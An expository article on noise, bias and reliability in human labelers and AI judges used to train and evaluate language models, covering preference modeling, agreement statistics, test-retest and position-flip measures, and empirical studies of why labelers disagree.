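# Noise and inconsistency in human labelers and AI judges

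## What noise and bias mean in a rater

A rater is a person, a program or another AI model that scores an AI system's answers, or compares two answers and picks the better one. Researchers also call raters annotators, graders, judges or verifiers. Developers use raters' judgments to train the system, and the judgments later help people decide whether to trust it. These judgments can contain both bias and noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging more judgments doesn't remove it. Noise is unwanted variation in the scores that different raters, or the same rater asked twice, give the same output.

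### Where raters act

Much current practice goes back to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices when nobody can write a formula for good behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips at a time, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred.

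*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. Second, labelers rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Each pair in a ranking gives a preference label, a record of which output the rater preferred, and these labels train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. This third step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the reward model scored outputs using only what it had already learned from the labelers, including any errors. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the labeling, and also relied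 mainly on its labelers to judge the finished models.

Some training skips the reward model. In mathematics or programming, a verifier can mark an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests, and that mark is the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them, often against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for sending the patient to a doctor, 3 for the right dose and −4 for an invented side effect. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets (5 − 4)/8,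 or 0.125. If the judge misses the invented side effect, the answer gets 0.625. One changed verdict can change the reward a lot, yet according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), work on rubric rewards has mostly used one fixed judge model and treated the choice of model as an implementation detail.

AI judges also evaluate finished systems, often in place of people. Plesner and colleagues imagine an "oracle" that always returns the true verdict, which human and AI raters only approximate.

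### From comparisons to scores

A preference label contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs one. The standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every output i has a hidden score rᵢ, and that the probability of a rater preferring i to j is

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

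The model therefore assumes that raters are noisy on close pairs and nearly unanimous on lopsided ones. Because people sometimes err even when the choice is easy, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which limits the predicted probability of the favored answer to 95%.

Disagreement also determines the size of the fitted gap between two outputs' scores. If labelers pick output A over output B 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If they pick A every time, the best-fitting gap has no upper limit. The formula gives the same 1.1 whether the 75% split comes from people who all waver or from three quarters who firmly prefer A and a quarter who just as firmly prefer B.

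### The error equation

The vocabulary of bias and noise owes a good deal to *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defined bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability, and gave the equation that joins them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

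Each error is the average error b, which is the bias, plus a leftover n that averages zero. The squared error is then b² + 2bn + n². Averaged over many judgments, the middle term vanishes because n averages zero. The mean squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the average of n², which is the noise variance.

Take an output whose true score is 7, and two raters who each score it three times.

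| | Scores | Bias | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5, 5, 5 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Rater B | 5, 7, 9 | 0 | about 2.7 | about 2.7 |

By the equation, B is the better rater. Suppose a second output has a true score of 8. If A is harsh by exactly two points on everything, A always gives 5 to the first output and 6 to the second, which ranks them correctly. B, with the same scatter as before, gives the second output 6, 8 or 10. Three of the nine equally likely pairs of scores put the worse output ahead, so B gets the order wrong a third of the time.

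Training often needs only the order of the scores or the gaps between them. A constant offset cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. It also cancels out in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Plesner and colleagues use, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. Rater A may well be more useful for such training.

A's advantage depends on the harshness being constant. Suppose A takes two points off short answers and nothing off long ones, and the better output is the short one. A then gives the better output 6 and the worse one 7. Repeating A's ratings won't correct the order, whereas the average of many scores from B approaches the true score. Measuring bias also requires a true score to compare with, while anyone can measure noise without one by having several raters score the same case and looking at the spread.

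### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write mostly about what they call system noise, the variation among people who are supposed to be interchangeable, such as a court's judges or an insurance company's underwriters. A team of labelers is such a system. Their book splits system noise into parts, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to radiation oncology, gives the formula: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

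Level noise is a difference in labelers' average severity. For example, two labelers score the same chatbot answers, and one averages 5 out of 10 while the other averages 7. Pattern noise is a difference in how labelers respond to particular cases, after adjusting for their average severity. For example, one labeler might mark down jokes while another marks down hedging. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary circumstances, such as when a labeler gives a summary an 8 in the morning but a 6 at the end of a long shift.

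In a small example, labeler P gives a plain factual answer 6 and a joking answer 4, while labeler Q gives them 6 and 8. The variance between the labelers is 0 on the plain answer and 4 on the joking one, so the system noise variance averages 2. Half of this is level noise, because P's average of 5 and Q's average of 7 each lie one point from the overall average of 6, for a variance of 1. After correction for those averages, P's score is still one point high on the plain answer and one point low on the joking one, and Q's is the reverse, which accounts for the other 1. P and Q agree on the plain answer only because their differences in level and pattern cancel there. One round of scoring isn't enough to tell whether P dislikes jokes or was having a bad afternoon, so somebody would have to ask P to score the answers again.

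In a passage that Econlib quotes, *Noise* argues that interactions between particular judges and particular cases (pattern noise) usually outweigh differences in judges' overall levels (level noise). Comparing two outputs removes level noise from preference labels, since a harsh labeler can still pick the better answer, but it doesn't remove pattern noise. Sibony says in *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones, which is some support for collecting comparisons.

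What counts as noise also depends on how many raters share the work. P's dislike of jokes is pattern noise in a team, where other labelers dilute it, but it becomes a bias in the training data if P scores everything. When a developer replaces a team of labelers with one AI judge, the judge's severity and habits likewise become bias, and only its occasion noise is still noise. An AI judge has occasion noise because it usually samples its words at random, so it can return different verdicts on identical input. A fixed formula does fit Kahneman's 2021 description of algorithms to Science Friday, as noise-free because the same problem put in twice gives the same answer.

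### When there is no true score

The arithmetic above assumes a true score of 7. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's skeptical review of the book, objects that variation can only be noise if there is a signal for it to obscure. The book partly concedes this. It says its error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments" (a line also quoted in Hai-Jew's *Book review*, 2023), because the idea of error depends on a true value. Yet criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, seems to be an evaluative judgment.

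The objection that there may be no true value to measure against applies more strongly to preference labels than to most other labels. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A verifier that checks arithmetic has a true value to find, but it is much less clear that a labeler choosing between the poems does.

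I think two replies are available, and neither restores everything.

 

Kahneman and Sibony define noise as *unwanted* variability, and they don't object to film reviewers disagreeing. An organization that has to act consistently may not want its decisions to depend on who is assigned the case, even if no single decision is correct. Likewise, a developer may not want a reward to depend on which labeler was on shift. But these objections are about fairness and predictability, which squared error does not measure.

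The other reply is to choose a target, such as the average judgment of everyone who will use the system, which gives bias and noise exact meanings again. But someone has to choose the population, and they can't use statistics to decide. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

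Even when the true score is known, squared error penalizes a rating two points too high as much as one two points too low. Prospect cites the book's example of an elevator maker, for whom underestimating the maximum load is costly but overestimating it is catastrophic. Similarly, a rater makes a worse error by passing a dangerous answer than by rejecting a harmless one.

What disagreement between labelers means depends on the task. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) arrange labeling tasks on a scale. Tasks like counting how often the name Susan appears in a document are at one end, and disagreement on them means someone made a mistake. Image classification is in the middle, because guidelines can define the categories well and still leave some pictures ambiguous. Tasks such as identifying sexist language are at the other end, because labelers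 have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll want disagreement on these subjective tasks kept and studied, but they add that the tasks also contain plain noise, so not every disagreement on them is meaningful.

### Four things that look alike in the data

Suppose two labelers compare the same pair of replies to someone who has just lost a job, and they pick different replies. The dataset contains two opposite labels, which could have at least four causes.

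One labeler may have made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the interface as typical causes. A useful test is whether the labeler would take the answer back. One model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test, defining a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejects it on review.

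The two labelers may also want different things, one valuing candor and the other comfort. Both read the replies carefully, and each would make the same choice next month. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for this sort of disagreement in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), where it also covers cases in which two or more views are plausible. In their equations, Chew and colleagues represent it as a stable difference in what each annotator takes the correct label to be, separate from fatigue, carelessness and general severity. Averaging the two labels produces a compromise that possibly neither labeler holds, rather than a better estimate of a truth they both missed.

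They may also have answered different questions. The instructions asked for the more "helpful" reply, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that one labeler can take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance. It differs from misreading a clear instruction because the wording allows all three meanings. Two labelers with identical values could disagree for this reason alone, and the remedy is to clarify the instructions.

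Efforts to make raters consistent can go too far. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA study that sorted television programs by how violent they were, using rules designed to make the coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The measurement was reliable, meaning that it gave repeatable results, but it was not valid, meaning that it did not capture what viewers understand by violence.

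Finally, a labeler may have had no settled opinion. Survey researchers have used the term "non-attitude" since the 1960s for an answer that someone gives to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding a view. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some information. Somebody who picks the first reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and training on that can be defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes, which carry no information, or give them less weight.

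Asking the same labeler again only partly separates these causes. Careless slips and non-attitudes tend to change on a second asking, but differences in values and in how people read the word "helpful" hold steady. A labeler who consistently answers the wrong question therefore looks as dependable as one who answers the right one. Telling them apart takes other methods, such as interviewing labelers about what they thought the criterion meant.

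## How rater noise is measured

The common measures of rater noise all compare several judgments of the same output, but they differ in what they count as disagreement and how they account for chance agreement.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. If two raters mark 200 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe and give the same mark to 170, their raw agreement is 85%. Some of that agreement may be luck, because two raters who each marked 90% of the answers safe at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

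Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that would occur if each rater handed out labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The same 85% can give very different kappas:

| 200 answers | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Split | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
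| Each rater marks 50% safe | 85 | 85 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 |
| Each rater marks 90% safe | 165 | 5 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03/0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

Statisticians have argued for decades about low kappa values like the one in the second row. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing in 1990 how kappa can be unduly low when raters almost always agree. Critics also reject the assumption behind pₑ. Raters may mark most answers safe because most answers are safe, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa gives them no credit for recognizing this. Gwet's alternative, AC1, sets chance agreement for two labels at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one label. AC1 is 0.70 in the first row, the same as kappa, but 0.82 in the second. In one lopsided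 example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative while AC1 is close to the raw agreement.

The low kappa in the second row still reflects a real problem. Each rater marks 20 answers unsafe, but they agree on only 5 of them, so a second rater would confirm only a quarter of the first rater's "unsafe" marks, compared with 85% in the first row. That confirmation rate is the relevant figure for someone using the labels to find unsafe answers, while the 15% of split verdicts shows how often the choice of rater changes the result. Readers can calculate both figures if a study publishes all four counts.

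Kappa covers two raters and treats all disagreements alike, so a 1 against a 2 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by their distance on the scale. For messy data with many annotators, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, describes Krippendorff's alpha as the default, because it accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings:

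α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool. Alpha depends heavily on how the analyst measures disagreement. Suppose two labelers score three answers, giving 2 and 3 to the first, 5 and 5 to the second, and 8 and 7 to the third. With squared distances, Dₒ is 0.67 and Dₑ is 10.4, so alpha is 0.94. If the analyst treats the scores as unordered labels, Dₒ is still 0.67 but Dₑ is only 0.93, so alpha falls to 0.29.

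The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences, usually between items. The consistency ICC ignores constant differences in severity between raters, while the absolute-agreement ICC counts them as error. If one labeler scores three answers 4, 6 and 8 and another scores them 6, 8 and 10, the consistency ICC is 1 but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates a systematic difference between raters, though not which rater is right. An ICC is also hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports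 medicine* lists ten forms.

Like other reliability ratios, the ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the same two labelers had scored three answers closer in quality, with one giving 4, 5 and 6 and the other 6, 7 and 8, the absolute-agreement ICC would have been 0.33, although the labelers differ by two points in both cases.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient can fail to reflect a judge's errors. Zhu built 210 short science answers with known contents and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each against a ten-point checklist. On the 180 answers that got usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points. KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes/no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true ones, so a perfect judge would have looked hardly any more reliable. In simulations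 with the judge's error rate held fixed, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure therefore means little unless it is reported with how much the items varied.

### Asking the same rater again

Test-retest reliability is how well a rater's judgments agree with their own earlier judgments of the same items. For scores, researchers usually measure it with the correlation between two occasions or an ICC, and for labels they can use kappa or alpha. Test-retest reliability captures occasion noise in both people and AI judges. A plain correlation misses any uniform shift, so a labeler who scores every item one point lower in the afternoon still gets a correlation of 1. The gap between occasions also matters for people, who may remember their first answers if it is short and change their minds if it is long.

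The Stanford chapter gives a formula that turns a reliability coefficient into an error bar:

standard error of measurement = (standard deviation of the scores) × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The 95% interval around each score is roughly 3.2 points either way, which is wide given that most people would call a reliability of 0.90 excellent.

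The flip rate is easier to picture:

flip rate = 1 − (verdicts that match the item's most common verdict / all verdicts)

If a judge compares the same two outputs ten times and picks A eight times, its flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, is 20%. In a two-way choice, the flip rate can't exceed 50%. Two new verdicts will disagree more often than the flip rate might suggest, since a judge that picks A 80% of the time in the long run will disagree with itself on 32% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An average flip rate doesn't show how the flips are spread across items. An average of 5% could mean that every verdict is slightly unstable, or that one item in ten is a coin toss and the rest never change.

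Developers can make the flip rate zero by fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. This only hides the noise, because the recorded verdict is still one random draw from those the judge could have given. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They had three AI judges answer the same questions 100 times, changing only the seed, and calculated the agreement between the judges in each round. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, with half of the rounds between 0.395 and 0.469. A published agreement figure from a single round is therefore also noisy.

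All these rates also depend on how researchers treat outputs that contain no readable verdict. Zhu's judge gave fewer than ten readable verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers. Counting every unreadable verdict as wrong would raise its error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

When a judge compares two outputs, researchers can ask again with the order reversed:

position flip rate = pairs for which the judge picks a different output after the swap / all pairs

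*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that a judge that always picks the first output has perfect test-retest reliability. Its position flip rate, however, is 100%, because its verdict changes whenever the outputs are swapped. A judge that picks at random has a position flip rate of 50%, so ordinary noise also raises the rate. Researchers therefore also need to repeat comparisons without swapping the outputs. If 10% of verdicts change on a same-order repeat and 25% change after a swap, the order accounts for roughly the extra 15 points. Swapping can't expose a preference for longer outputs, because an output keeps its length wherever it appears.

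### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures several kinds of noise at once by splitting the variance of the scores into parts. It then uses those parts to predict how reliable other designs would be. The numbers below are from an invented example in which people score chatbot answers out of 10.

| Source of variation | Variance (invented) |
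|---|---|
| Real differences between answers | 6 |
| Some raters are harsher than others (level noise) | 1 |
| Raters respond differently to particular answers (stable pattern noise) | 2 |
| The same rater gives a different score next time (occasion noise) | 1 |

To separate the last two rows, each rater has to score every answer at least twice.

If the scores only have to rank the answers, harshness doesn't matter, and the reliability with r raters who each score everything t times is

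G = 6 / (6 + 2/r + 1/(r × t))

One rater scoring once gives a reliability of 0.67. Having that rater score five times raises it only to 0.73, and more repeats can never raise it above 0.75, because the rater's personal reactions to particular answers don't average out. Five raters scoring once each give 0.91 with the same number of scores. If the level of the scores matters too, 1/r is added to the denominator, which lowers the single-score figures to 0.60 for one rater and 0.88 for five.

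According to the formula, for a fixed number of scores, adding new raters is always at least as good as having the same raters score again, because each new rater's score also has its own independent occasion noise. Repeat scores make sense when they cost much less or when only one person is qualified to judge.

For AI judges, the wording of the prompt is another source of variation. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which three models, each with four versions of a prompt, scored 120 pieces of student writing five times. Repeated scores from a single model and prompt agreed closely, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of one score was only 0.74 when differences between models and prompts counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four scores from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the size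 of each variance, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a test in which three AI judges rated 141 chatbot responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and judges' different reactions to particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between a judge's repeated ratings of the same response accounted for less than 0.5%. That share is so small partly because random changes in individual verdicts mostly cancel out over 141 responses, while a judge's leniency affects all of them. Repeat noise was large on individual responses, so it matters to developers who train on individual verdicts.

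Adding more items can make the error bars more misleading when one judge rates them all with one prompt, because the intervals narrow around that judge's result. Messing ran simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

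Differences between judges count as error only if the score is meant to generalize beyond those judges. The combined score from Kishore's three models (four prompts, one run each) has a reliability of 0.98 if those models are the only judges of interest, and 0.93 if it is used to estimate the score any capable model would give.

### Signs of trouble on single items

The statistics so far describe a whole set of ratings. Developers may also want to know which particular scores to distrust.

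Psychometricians developed item response models for exams, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one to separate an answer's quality from a judge's scoring habits. The probability that the judge gives the answer a score of k or more is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

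Here θ is the answer's hidden quality, βₖ is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers near that threshold (unrelated to Krippendorff's α). Choi and colleagues gave each judge its original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but all four share one θ for each answer. The fitted model also gives an uncertainty for every θ, which shows which answers' quality is still unclear from the scores.

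The study reports two summary figures. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread in estimated quality among answers with the same score changes between prompt versions, and the study accepts values below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty, and the study's minimum is 0.7. None of the seven models met both standards on every criterion. Results can also meet one standard and fail the other. On image tasks, marginal reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but prompt consistency was 0.16 to 1.32, above the 0.1 limit.

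Choi and colleagues treat low marginal reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this ratio, too, depends on how much the answers vary. One result supports Zhu's objection: all seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for the understandability of dialogue, a yes/no criterion. When every judge scores poorly on the same criterion, the criterion or the sample is a likely cause.

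A judge is also inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no ranking fits all three verdicts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looked for such cycles in four older models' verdicts on news summaries. Each of the 30 documents had eight summaries, which makes 56 triples per document, and the models were asked about each pair three times. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, depending on the judge and the criterion, compared with 25% for random verdicts. However, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

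Many documents contain at least one cycle largely because each has 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples formed cycles independently, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed at that rate. At 4.1%, the same calculation predicts about 90%, but only 50% of documents had one, so the cycles were clustered in fewer documents. In the worst document, 30.4% of triples were cycles. Some clustering is expected because one inconsistent verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that single verdict creates six. Cycles are therefore better for finding documents to recheck than for estimating how often a judge errs. Counting cycles also doesn't detect errors that follow a consistent rule. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle.

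Gupta and Kumar also tested conformal prediction, which puts a range around each of the judge's scores. The researcher takes a sample of outputs with human scores and records how far the judge's score was from the human score for each one. If at least 90% of the gaps are no bigger than 1, a new judge score of 4 gets the set {3, 4, 5}. As long as new outputs resemble the sample, at least 90% of such sets will contain the human score. On a five-point scale, the average set had about 3 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for both fluency and factual consistency with the source, so the sets for the last two ruled out almost no scores.

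Gupta and Kumar treat a wide set as a warning about a particular summary. Across all judges and criteria, width correlated with the judge's actual error (0.58), but within single criteria the correlation was much weaker, from −0.01 to 0.34. This is probably because every summary gets the same margin for a given judge and criterion, so the sets differ in width only because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 gets all five values and a score of 5 gets three. Width therefore indicates a good deal about how well a judge handles a criterion, but little about a single summary beyond the score it received. A margin that varied by item could do better.

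### Errors made every time

Measures of noise can miss a consistent bias. If a judge adds a point to every long answer, on every run and with every prompt, its flip rate can be zero, its test-retest reliability perfect and its verdicts free of cycles. If other judges do the same, agreement between judges will also be high. In generalizability theory, the extra point counts as signal because it is a stable difference between answers, and an item response model fitted to the judge's scores includes it in θ.

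Kishore planted an error like this in the simulated data. The combined AI scores correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and the two averages were almost equal. None of the reliability or agreement checks detected the error. Kishore found it by subtracting the human scores from the AI scores and testing whether the difference depended on length. Each additional standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, raised the AI score by 0.23 points relative to the human score.

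That test required a second set of scores without the error, and a guess about what to look for. Checking a judge against correct answers known in advance is more direct, and it shows which way the judge errs and on which items, which repeat measurements cannot. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so Zhu knew which lines to rewrite.

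Without correct answers to compare against, researchers can test raters by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two outputs. They can pad an answer with empty sentences to test whether raters prefer length, or rewrite it in a more confident tone to test whether raters reward confidence. Each test catches only the error it was designed to find. Comparing a judge with human scores can also miss errors. If people overrate long answers too, a judge that copies them will appear accurate. Exposing the error requires answers with planted mistakes, or pairs that differ only in length.

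## How much human labelers disagree with each other and with themselves

When two labelers compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Researchers know much less about how often a labeler would repeat their own choice, because few projects ask a labeler the same question twice.

### Agreement between labelers

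Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the labelers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose labels OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues compared single crowdworkers with the majority of the others who had labeled the same pair, and found 66% agreement. Matching a majority is usually easier than matching one person, so two of those crowdworkers probably agreed less often.

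Ties can change these figures a great deal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), human labelers, most of them graduate students, agreed with each other 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, but 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students on a graduate course labeled 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair and "no preference" as an option. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. Anthropic's original labelers had to choose one answer, whereas OpenAI's could rank outputs as tied, so Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 72.6% aren't directly comparable.

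Newer datasets fall in the same range. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 overall, ranging from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

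The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels. Its own model predicted 65.68% of preferences correctly, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts prefer one report. Two random experts then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), while a model that always picks the more popular report matches a random expert 83% of the time. The upper bound would be as low as 71.4% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The model may therefore have had more room to improve than the comparison implies.

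### Why labelers disagree

Dsouza and Kovatchev designed their study to separate the effects of the items, the annotators and the task format. Each student scored every answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers and marked how much better the winner was. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. Comparing answers was no more reliable than scoring them, despite Sibony's view that relative judgments tend to be less noisy.

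Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared the answer each student's scores favored with the same student's direct choice. The two matched on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different students' direct choices matched. In most of the mismatches, either the scores or the direct choice showed no preference. A student's scores and direct choice favored opposite answers on 12% of pairs, while two different students directly chose opposite answers on 19%.

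Most pairs that the students strongly disagreed on in one format didn't cause strong disagreement in the other, and the overlap was only 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The data offer limited support for this. With only two students per item, whether they disagree on a particular one is partly luck, so the overlap would be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

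Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for causes by reading labelers' explanations. They first had eight highly ranked reward models score the pairs in Anthropic's dataset. For about 26% of pairs, no more than three of the eight sided with the human label, and for 7% none did. Three new annotators then labeled 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and explained each decision. Yeh and colleagues sorted the unreliable labels into six sources:

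| Source of unreliability | Labels that all eight models and most annotators rejected | Pairs with two bad answers | Pairs that split the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original labeler | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
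| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Most of the labels that nearly everyone rejects are plain mistakes. For example, one original labeler preferred an answer that told the user to ask their dog what it wanted for Christmas over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. But mistakes account for only 2% of the disagreements among the new annotators. Almost all of those disagreements came from subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds. For instance, two labelers may both object to risky advice but differ on how much risk is acceptable. The percentages are rough because they come from small groups of hand-sorted examples. The reward models also learned from preference data and may share its biases, so they aren't a neutral standard.

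*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories. Most of the disagreements arose from factors such as underspecified requests and differences in the style of the answers.

Some disagreement follows from who the labelers are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, choosing mostly borderline requests. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while men and more educated or more liberal people tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. Traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests, but a developer still couldn't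 predict a person's ratings from demographics alone. Li and colleagues regard the disagreement as information about people's values and want safety systems to model it instead of averaging it away.

### The same labeler, asked twice

A 2023 review by Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, *Consistency is Key*, found that language-processing research rarely reports how well annotators agree with themselves. In a separate 2023 experiment, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had people label the same possible hate speech on different occasions, in English and German. People agreed with themselves significantly less than dataset builders usually assume. The researchers had also expected labels to be less stable when the language changed, but found no such effect.

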